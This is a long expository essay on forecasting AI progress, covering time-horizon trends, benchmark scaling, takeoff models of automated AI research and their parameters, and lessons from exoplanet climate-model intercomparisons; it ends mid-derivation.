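The AI Futures Project replaced the model in December 2025. The new model relates the time horizon to "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, and still allows each doubling of the horizon to be easier than the last. Its forecast for the full automation of coding was about three years later than the old model's, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. The group moved its forecasts earlier again during 2026.

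### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time, because a test that is hard enough to challenge new models gives older ones a score near zero. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

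where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best reproduce all the scores at once, without using the models' release dates. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To make the units easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts capability into METR's time horizon in minutes:

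time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

By this formula, a gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the time horizon by 7.6 each year, doubling it about every four months. They project a horizon of 17 weeks for October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Extending GPT-5's measured horizon at the same rate for 15 months gives about 29 hours in late 2026, fairly close to the work week reported for GPT-6 Astra.

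Ho and colleagues also extended the trend as it stood in September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated the next year's progress. They chose that date to make the test difficult, since it came just before the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that later set a new record in the test was a reasoning model.

The best fit with a single bend in the trend has capability growing by 0.352 units a year before April 2024 and 0.689 after. Over three years, the slower rate would multiply the time horizon by about 50 and the faster rate by about 2,000. A forecaster therefore has to decide how much of the older data still applies.

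The bend might also be partly noise. Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data with no acceleration, and it falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. Kwa and colleagues found signs of a similar change in 2024, but this is only partly independent evidence, because both teams studied many of the same AI models.

A single scale also hides differences between skills. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which applies Ho and colleagues' method with different units, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On software engineering alone, Fable leads by 167 to 164, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

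### How earlier projections turned out

In 2025, forecasts of a sharp acceleration were too high. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that AI could reach an 8-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5's was just over two hours. A commenter on tdo's page pointed out that the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027* reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was a little over an hour. Another noted that *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% on a popular coding benchmark by the end of August, when the best score was about 75%.

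Forecasts closer to the established trend were too low in 2026. In January, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, Cotra considered that much too conservative because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). If GPT-6 Astra's work week means 40 hours, it is at the top of Cotra's range. But with a doubling time of 3.6 months, going from 24 to 40 hours takes less than three months.

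A forecast for tasks that AI models do without writing out their reasoning missed by more. Using data up to April 2026, a research team predicted that the time horizon for these tasks could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated that it would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The team later tested GPT-6 Astra, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) gives a probable range of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra had nearly reached the limit of what the tasks could measure, but even its lowest plausible value, 8 minutes, is above the 2028 figure.

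These cases are too few to show which curve is best. They also overlap, since most use METR's tasks and the same few AI models. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by AI models under human direction, identifies the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes as a general weakness of the field.

### Test tasks and real work

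Even an accurate forecast of METR's measure may not predict how useful AI is at work. METR's November update included open-ended tasks that require judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), AI models designed new tests for AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can more easily reward an AI for passing a test that a program checks than for showing good judgment, so the two abilities may improve at different rates.

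Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, time horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the original *AI 2027* scenario, the ratios were 111 and 114. Naam also argued that the internal horizon is growing much more slowly than projected.

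Naam's comparison has weaknesses. It converts scores on the Epoch index into time horizons instead of using measured ones, and people may give AI some tasks at work that nobody could complete. The 80% horizon also depends on the choice of curve, and METR found that reasonable alternatives could double it for recent models.

At 50% success, OpenAI's data suggest faster growth. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI (2026) estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March. If success falls with task length as steeply as it did for GPT-5 on METR's tasks, the 50% horizon grew about 3.6 times in those seven months, a doubling time of just under four months. This is close to METR's rate, although the horizon is only a few hours on OpenAI's tasks, compared with a work week on METR's. The calculation also assumes that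 OpenAI's researchers gave AI equally hard tasks in March and October.

### Could a trend have predicted ARC-AGI-3?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) launched it in March with the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, people could solve every game, while the best AI models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard test set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard set-up (reported in Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

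The change from 1% to 70.3% is easier to compare with other trends when expressed as odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds rose from about 1:99 to about 2.4:1 in eight months, a factor of more than 230, or nearly eight doublings.

METR's trend implies much slower progress on any single task. If an AI has a 1% chance of completing a long software task and its time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, its chance after eight months is about 3%, assuming GPT-5's slope. A forecaster who assumed ARC-AGI-3 would follow the same pattern would have been wrong by more than 65 percentage points.

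The early scores on ARC-AGI-3 did not help either, because a score under 1% is compatible with a steep rise the following month or several years later. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have done well enough on them to show where the S-shaped curve becomes steep.

The history of other tests would have been a better guide. On the preceding version, ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 (Chollet and colleagues, 2025, *ARC-AGI-2*), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% eighteen months later. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often reach their limit within two years of release. In March 2026, a forecaster could reasonably have expected high scores on ARC-AGI-3 by early 2028, but had no good basis for predicting 70% by November.

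More informative measurements might have narrowed the range. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave small models hints, which revealed differences that ordinary scores near zero had hidden. A similar approach could record how many of a game's rules an AI works out before it fails. The adapted set-up raised Astra's score by 30 points without changing the model, so a forecast would have to specify the set-up as well as the date.

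## Why do takeoff models disagree about whether AI progress would feed on itself?

A forecaster can extend a capability trend without knowing what drives it, but the trend may change if AI takes over the research behind it. Takeoff models describe what would happen then, and many start from the same equation. In the equation's simplest form, progress accelerates if a number, r, is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. Published ranges for r run from 0.4 to 4. Modellers also disagree about whether a shortage of computing power would stop the acceleration even if r is high.

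### The basic equation

The economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation in 1995 that AI researchers have since adapted. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes it as

Ȧ = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

- A is the level of AI software, and Ȧ ("A-dot") is how fast it is rising.
- R is the amount of research under way.
- λ, between 0 and 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as much research produces only twice as much progress.
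- β sets how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves. It has no connection with the β in mantle models or scaling laws.
- δ is a constant that depends on the units.

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, δ·R^λ·A^(−β). If β is positive and research stays constant, growth slows as A rises. Industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research to keep growing steadily, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

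Now suppose that AI does all the research and the amount of computing power is fixed. Better software lets the same computers do more research, so R grows in proportion to A^η. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λη−β), which is the same as

(A^β)^(r−1), where r = λη/β

The level of AI software, A, has no natural unit, but A^β grows with the total research done so far, after adjusting for duplicated work. The number r is how many times software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each round of research improves AI by more than the next round requires, so growth speeds up.

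The table follows ten doublings of A^β, assuming that the first takes three months.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Growth rate after ten doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | A quarter of the original | 5 years |
| 1.0 | The same | Unchanged | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | Four times the original | 17 months |

With r at 1.2, A becomes infinite after 23 months. Since that can't happen, something the equation omits has to slow progress down first.

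### Bursts and ceilings

Progress could be very fast even if r is below 1. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that soon after AI can do all AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Progress would therefore jump when automation arrived, and r would determine only whether it then accelerated further.

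Suppose A^β had been doubling once a year, and automation makes growth ten times faster overnight. If r is 0.8, A^β still doubles about six times in the first year, and growth takes six and a half years to fall back to its old rate. If r is 1.2, A^β reaches infinity in the equation in less than nine months. But after the first three months, A^β has doubled about twice if r is 0.8 and about three times if r is 1.2, so an observer would find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

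An r above 1 may also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", which can happen if AI improves only some of the software that developers need. Suppose a training run has two stages that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one. Even if that stage no longer needs any computing power, the run still needs half the original amount, so overall efficiency can at most double. Some kinds of software also have a natural limit. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can become at most twice as efficient.

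Cunningham and colleagues add that the acceleration could be narrow. AI might become much better at tasks a computer can check, including improving its own algorithms, while advancing slowly at messier work.

### Estimating r from the past

Modellers estimate r from the period when people did nearly all AI research. If software efficiency and research effort both grew at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if efficiency doubles every 9 months and the research workforce doubles every 12, r is 12/9, or about 1.3. Using this figure for automated research is an extrapolation, because it assumes that a large population of AI systems doing research would face the same returns as a smaller population of humans.

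In 2023, Davidson published an early formal takeoff model, centred on computing power, for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Eth and Davidson's later report concentrates on software. Using evidence from several areas of computing, it concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which implies an r above 1.

Tadepalli compares this estimate with others, including one by Ege Erdil and colleagues, one by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and two by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for the research group Epoch AI.

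| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli (2026) | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
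| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several fields | None given | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but four of the six ranges extend both above and below 1. The estimates also depend on what counts as research effort. Tadepalli uses staff numbers at leading laboratories, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year, and gets an r of 1.07. Including the computing power that laboratories use for experiments makes research effort grow faster and lowers r to 0.80. Counting research and engineering staff across the whole sector instead, which grew by only about 23% a year, raises r to about 4.4.

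Ho and Whitfill consider the historical evidence too weak to settle the matter and call for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and computing power, which would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

### Can researchers replace computing power?

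Researchers test many of their ideas by training models, which takes compute. The basic equation leaves out this need for compute. If compute is fixed, a huge increase in automated researchers might leave most of them waiting to run experiments. But they could also choose experiments more carefully and learn more from small ones.

Economists describe how well one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use it to combine research compute, K, and labour, L, into effective research effort:

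F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight on compute. The table shows the factor by which F grows when labour increases and compute stays fixed, assuming labour and compute have equal weight.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 0.61 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
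| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, σ, can reverse the conclusion about acceleration for the same r. If σ is above 1, labour can replace compute, and an r above 1 is enough for progress to accelerate. If σ is exactly 1, the weight on compute reduces the effect of r, so equal weights halve an r of 1.2 to an effective 0.6. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did become easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could cause an explosion by themselves, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

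The table also shows why past data may not help much. With ten times the labour, elasticities of 0.9 and 1 give almost the same result, yet only 0.9 imposes a ceiling. That ceiling, 512, is high enough to allow an enormous burst of progress.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. If a company's wages double relative to the price of compute, the formula implies that it will use the same amount of compute per employee when σ is 0, twice as much when σ is 1, and six times as much when σ is 2.58.

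The σ of 2.58 comes from counting compute directly. Compute had become much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee, which suggests that compute and labor are good substitutes. A σ of −0.10 comes from counting instead how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models had grown so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

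The data are thin, with 27 observations that each cover one company in one year, and the staff numbers include people who don't do research. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. A constant ratio of any size would give the same σ, but a ratio that changed over time could make both results wrong.

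Whitfill and Wu's first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated the price of compute differently, though they describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check they tried. The lower estimate's margin of error still includes 1, so it does not clearly favour either side.

Forethought responds to the compute objection by arguing that past algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so a fixed set of computers could run more and more experiments. This works if the experiments can stay the same size. If they must grow with the largest models, better algorithms lead to larger models and larger experiments, and the number of experiments stays the same. How large experiments must be depends partly on how well researchers can predict large training runs from small ones. Marin's loss forecast is encouraging because it used 300 times less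 compute than the run it predicted, but it tested a single recipe, not a new idea that might behave differently at scale.

### Two conditions instead of one

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, objects to a different part of the basic equation, its assumption that all research labour is interchangeable. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

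Tadepalli's model divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much AI accomplishes on those tasks with a given amount of compute. Unlike in ordinary usage, efficiency here includes doing the same task better.

The tasks are complements, meaning that doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. As a result, neither kind of progress can sustain an acceleration alone:

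- **Efficiency alone** leaves research waiting for the tasks that only people can do. With Tadepalli's baseline elasticity, automating half of the tasks allows at most about 6 times the original research effort, however cheap the automated half becomes. Automating 90% raises the limit to about 370 times.
- **Capability alone** spreads a fixed amount of compute over more and more tasks. The number of automated researchers does not grow, so diminishing returns eventually slow progress.

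The model therefore has two returns to research, and acceleration requires both to exceed 1:

r_E = λη/β and r_C = λμ/[(1−σ)β]

The first, for efficiency, is the r of the basic equation. The second is for capability, and μ sets how quickly the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as software improves. Here σ is the elasticity between research tasks, not the elasticity between labour and experimental compute that Whitfill and Wu estimated. Nobody has measured σ, so Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of automation. Davidson's 2023 model used 0.67. Such values draw on how well machines replace workers across whole economies, which may be a poor guide to how well they do so in an AI laboratory.

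Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons to estimate capability. If AI can do every task up to a certain length, the automated share of research is the share of work hours spent on tasks up to that length. A curve fitted to METR's tasks implies that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining work. The tasks longer than four hours determine the curve, but there are only 15 of them, and the longest takes 18.5 hours. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is already about a work week, so applying the curve to the current best models requires extrapolating beyond METR's tasks.

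### An even chance, with reservations

Tadepalli's baseline is 1.07 for the efficiency return (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the capability return (0.60 to 8.22). Both baselines exceed 1, but the intervals also include values below 1.

Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with randomly drawn inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, and in those draws progress accelerated. The capability condition alone held in 37%, the efficiency condition alone in 7%, and neither in 7%. The 49% depends on how widely the inputs vary, and Tadepalli chose their ranges to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli stresses that the figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

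The last column of the next table shows how much of the uncertainty about acceleration would disappear if we knew that row's input exactly. The first, second and last rows are growth factors per year.

| Input | Baseline | Range | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency | 2.5 | 1.5–7.5 | 45% |
| Growth in research staff | 2.4 | 1.9–3.2 | 11% |
| Distribution of task lengths | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | 2% |
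| Elasticity between tasks (σ) | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | 2% |
| Software's share of time-horizon growth | 46% | 31–71% | 1% |
| Growth in time horizon | 6.9 | 4.8–10.6 | 0% |

Efficiency progress matters most because its return is close to 1. None of the draws in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress accelerated, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Even if σ were 0, so that tasks could not replace one another, the baseline capability return would be about 1.35.

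The baseline for efficiency is a weighted average of four estimates that disagree widely. The first, based on the falling price of getting a fixed score on a set of difficult science questions, would give an r_E of 1.36 if used alone. Two others, based on the compute needed to train language models and image classifiers to a fixed standard, would give 1.15 and 1.07. The fourth counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, and would give 0.10. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the first estimate, because it is the closest to the quantity used in the model, and a sixth to each of the others. Equal weights would give an r_E of 0.92 and change the baseline forecast from acceleration to slowdown.

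### What the two-part model leaves out

The only compute in Tadepalli's model is the inference compute that runs automated researchers. The model does not limit how many experiments they can run, so it leaves out Whitfill and Wu's main concern. The elasticity of substitution might decide the whole question in Whitfill and Wu's model, but it accounts for 2% of the uncertainty in Tadepalli's, partly because it describes a different kind of substitution there. A sensitivity analysis ranks only the assumptions that the modeller chose to vary, so Tadepalli's could not show how much a limit on experiments would matter.

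Training compute is also missing, and the fourth efficiency estimate shows why this could matter. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. If that pattern continues, better algorithms may be of limited use without more computers.

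Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability is min(A, T)·T and T is training compute. Better algorithms raise A, which helps until A reaches T. After that, improvements to algorithms add nothing, however many researchers work on them. But the historical pattern could also exist because developers expected compute to grow, which gave them good reason to look for improvements that work at large scale. If compute stopped growing, they might look for and find different ones.

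Tadepalli's model also assumes that some tasks always remain for people, so it can't represent fully automated research. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task, although some forecasters expect such judgment to be a major cause of acceleration.

### Is the feedback already strong enough?

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI could do all AI research. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the present feedback, with people still involved, could sustain an acceleration without more staff or compute. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

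1. The return to research, as in the basic equation. They estimate it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year.
2. The proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
3. The number of points that the index rises when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). They estimate this at 6.5.

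The second quantity, the productivity gain per index point, therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. To estimate it, Cunningham and colleagues use a survey in which Anthropic staff said Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's best model had gained 16 points on the index since February 2025, when such tools had no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. They think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but also that the gain per point is increasing.

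Their conclusion that the feedback is too weak depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows. They cite one estimate that it grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the same survey evidence about how much AI helps researchers would imply that the feedback is already strong enough.

That evidence has its own problems. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) gave median estimates that AI had made them three times as fast but their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR (2026) also judged the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report to be little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

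Even with an accurate figure for productivity, researchers would still disagree about how much it speeds up progress. Anthropic observed a fourfold productivity gain and estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress through this channel would require a gain about ten times larger. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making labour five times faster would be enough. If progress is a power law in labour speed, Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent of about 0.19 and Redwood's about 0.43. A fourfold gain in labour speed would then make progress 1.3 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate and 1.8 times as fast by Redwood's.

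### What the laboratories have measured

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. In September, Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright of the Anthropic Institute published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate covers 378 categories of work and relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

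This is the closest published measurement of capability in Tadepalli's sense, but Tadepalli could not use it because Anthropic did not release the individual tasks and ratings. As a rough comparison, if all the work that Claude led counts as automated, the human share fell by about a quarter in six months, from 99% to 74%. Tadepalli's inputs imply a fall of more than 70% over the same length of time. The slower rate would give a capability return of about 0.8 instead of 3.45, so capability could be a bottleneck after all. However, a company may take time to hand over work that its AI can already do, in which case the share of work Claude led would understate its capability.

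OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, is also mainly about capability. It includes the rise from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, as well as October success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. If research tasks are complements, the 25% rate matters more than it would in a simple average, because the work AI does badly would slow the rest.

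The same report puts the median OpenAI researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. This bears on Cunningham and colleagues' second quantity, the share of research budgets that laboratories spend on running AI, for which they had found no data. By their formula, that share would have to be at least half for the present feedback to sustain itself, if the return to research is 1. The figure suggests that the spending is substantial, but OpenAI's own costs are probably below list prices, and it did not report the total research budget needed to calculate the share.

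METR also examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October. According to Globaia, METR found that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, mainly because it helped human researchers. This is evidence that the feedback exists, but it does not measure r. Even if r is below 1, progress can speed up while people hand over more tasks to AI, though it would slow once no tasks were left to hand over.

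None of these figures measures how quickly the compute needed for a fixed research task is falling, the most important input in Tadepalli's model. A laboratory could measure it by giving the same tasks to successive models and recording the compute each one needs to reach the same standard. To estimate r, it would also have to report how much its research effort grew over the same period. Sarma and colleagues recommend that laboratories develop standard ways to track the automation of their research, but note that competition makes each laboratory reluctant to be the first to share such data.

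### The resemblance to mantle models

The threshold at r = 1 resembles the one near χ = 0.95 in models of rocky planets. Both r and χ combine several uncertain exponents. Each has plausible values on both sides of its threshold, and crossing the threshold reverses the forecast.

Measuring the exponents more precisely might not be enough in either field. Geophysicists also need to know whether basal shear or normal stress breaks a planet's lid, and AI researchers need to know whether progress depends on total research compute or on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ cover the same companies and years, but differ because each assumes a different answer to the question about compute.

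Otherwise, χ and r are similar only in form. χ determines whether a hotter or larger planet is closer to having plates than a cooler or smaller one, but not whether either has them. In the basic takeoff equation, r directly determines whether progress accelerates. Each improvement also changes the speed of the next, so a small error in r leads to a forecast error that grows with time.

Theory and simulations of convection limit the exponents in mantle models to fairly narrow ranges, and the same physics applies to every planet. The exponents in r, by contrast, summarize a decade or so of decisions about whom to hire, what to study and how much compute to buy. Those decisions would change if AI did the research or if compute stopped growing, and r could change too.

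## How much should agreement among models count?

In November 2026, several forecasters moved towards similar, early dates for AI that outperforms human researchers. Agreement like this is strong evidence if the forecasts' errors are independent, but much weaker if the forecasts share data, equations or authors, because the same mistake can then affect several of them. Climate scientists have worked on this problem for decades, and researchers who model distant planets have recently adopted their methods.

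### Two kinds of ensemble

An ensemble is a set of models, or of runs of one model with varied settings, that researchers interpret together. Stamenković and Seager made an ensemble from one model by simulating 80,000 planets with the same equations but different numbers. In a multi-model ensemble, several groups apply their separately built models to the same problem.

Comparing separate models can reveal structural uncertainty, but a multi-model ensemble contains whatever models already exist, not a random sample of all reasonable ones. The models' builders may have read the same papers or copied one another's code.

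### Four climates for TRAPPIST-1e

TRAPPIST-1e is a rocky planet slightly smaller than Earth, about 40 light years away. It orbits a small red star every 6.1 days and receives about two-thirds as much starlight per square metre as Earth does. Before JWST observed the planet, *The TRAPPIST-1 Habitable Atmosphere Intercomparison (THAI). Part I* (Turbet, Fauchez and colleagues, 2021) compared four climate models' predictions for it. The models were ExoCAM, a branch of an American model of Earth's climate; LMD-Generic, from a laboratory in Paris; ROCKE-3D, from NASA; and the Unified Model, from Britain's Met Office.

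The project's four test cases combined two atmospheres, either nitrogen with a little carbon dioxide or carbon dioxide alone, with two surfaces, either dry land or a global ocean. Every group used the same starlight, gravity and planet size, and assumed that one side of the planet always faces the star. In the dry cases, they also gave the ground the same reflectivity and started with still air at 300 K. They ran each model until the planet emitted as much energy as it absorbed, then recorded ten orbits.

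The table gives the gap in average surface temperature between the warmest and coolest models. The ocean figures come from the project's second paper, by Denis Sergeev and colleagues.

| Atmosphere (1 bar) | Dry, no clouds | Ocean, with clouds |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly nitrogen | 7 K | 14 K |
| Mostly carbon dioxide | 6 K | 24 K |

In the dry cases, radiation flows differed between models by less than 5% through most of the atmosphere. Winds and upper-atmosphere temperatures differed more, and Turbet and colleagues found two main reasons. TRAPPIST-1e rotates at a speed close to the boundary between two wind patterns, and a model can settle into either. The models also use different numerical methods to damp disturbances near the top of the grid.

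Clouds caused most of the disagreement in the ocean cases. They reflect starlight and trap heat, but they are too small for a global model's grid, so each group represents them with its own approximate formulas. Clouds also block some of the starlight that passes through the atmosphere when the planet crosses its star. The *TRAPPIST Habitable Atmosphere Intercomparison (THAI) workshop report* (Fauchez, Turbet and colleagues, 2021) gives an early estimate that the models differed by about 20% in the number of crossings JWST would need to observe to detect the atmosphere. All four models predicted a temperate climate in both ocean cases, so they agreed on whether the planet could be habitable with these atmospheres, despite disagreeing about how cloudy it would be.

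Other comparisons found that models agreed less away from Earth-like conditions, so agreement inside the tested range was a poor guide to agreement outside it. Fauchez and colleagues describe one in which models of cloudy ocean planets differed by less than 8 K around a Sun-like star but by 20–30 K around a small red star. In another, programs that calculate radiation gave similar results at surface temperatures below about 300 K but differed by tens of watts per square metre at 320–360 K. For comparison, doubling the carbon dioxide in Earth's air initially traps about 4 watts per square metre. Some programs that calculate winds give very similar results for Earth and Mars but very different ones under Venus-like conditions.

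### Shared parts

Two of the four models, ROCKE-3D and the Unified Model, calculate radiation with the same program, SOCRATES, and in the dry nitrogen case they used identical input files. Their agreement about radiation in that case is therefore not an independent check.

For the carbon dioxide atmosphere, both models treated absorption the same way as LMD-Generic. ExoCAM used a different treatment, in a version designed for atmospheres with no more than 30% carbon dioxide. Later work showed that this version overestimates the greenhouse effect of pure carbon dioxide. The three models that agreed were right on this point, but their results were not independent confirmations because they shared the same treatment of absorption.

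The common rules also left out some uncertainty. Turbet and colleagues expected carbon dioxide to freeze out of the dry carbon dioxide atmosphere, but the groups switched this process off because not every model could simulate it. That sensibly narrowed the possible causes of the differences between models, but it also means the 6 K gap is not a margin of error for a real planet.

### From one comparison to a standard procedure

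THAI began as a plan that a group of scientists made at a conference in Wyoming in 2017. Its success led a NASA research network to support a permanent working group called CUISINES, short for Climates Using Interactive Suites of Intercomparisons Nested for Exoplanet Studies. Sohl, Fauchez and colleagues (2024), in *The CUISINES Framework for Conducting Exoplanet Model Intercomparison Projects, Version 1.0*, set out five principles for a comparison:

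1. Decide in advance which questions it should answer.
2. Design experiments that as many groups as possible can run, and advertise them widely.
3. Set a timetable that lets every group take part fully.
4. Convert the results into a form that astronomers can compare directly with observations.
5. Plan how to store and share the data.

These rules help because modellers often change their code to get an experiment to finish, regard the change as technical, and leave it out of the published paper. Someone who tries to repeat the work with another model then can't tell whether a different answer comes from the physics or the set-up. Korenaga had this problem with O'Neill and Lenardic's simulations of super-Earths.

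The second principle reflects an earlier failure. In 2017, members of a single modelling group proposed PALAEOTRIP, a comparison of radiation programs. Sohl and colleagues know of no published results from it, and think the invitation reached too few people.

By 2024, CUISINES was supporting ten comparisons of climate models, atmospheric chemistry models, and programs that infer an atmosphere's contents from its spectrum. One of them, CREME, treats Earth as an exoplanet so that modellers can check their results against real data. None of the ten covers planetary interiors, so the dispute about plate tectonics on super-Earths still has no comparison of this kind.

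The working group modelled its procedure on the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which has compared models of Earth's climate since 1995 and now involves 48 modelling groups. CMIP's early experiments were meant to document the models' systematic errors and find their causes before anyone judged how well the models performed. Comparing models is better suited to finding such errors than to finding the truth. Fauchez and colleagues report that Mars modellers could usually trace differences between their models to settings, but found it hard to draw deep scientific conclusions from those differences. Once spacecraft had returned more data, the modellers concentrated on comparing their models with observations of Mars.

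### What six similar models are worth

A simple formula shows how much shared error matters. Suppose that n models each make an error with variance s² (the average squared error), and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are identical. To find the variance of the average, add the n variances and the n(n−1) covariances, each equal to ρs², and divide by n²:

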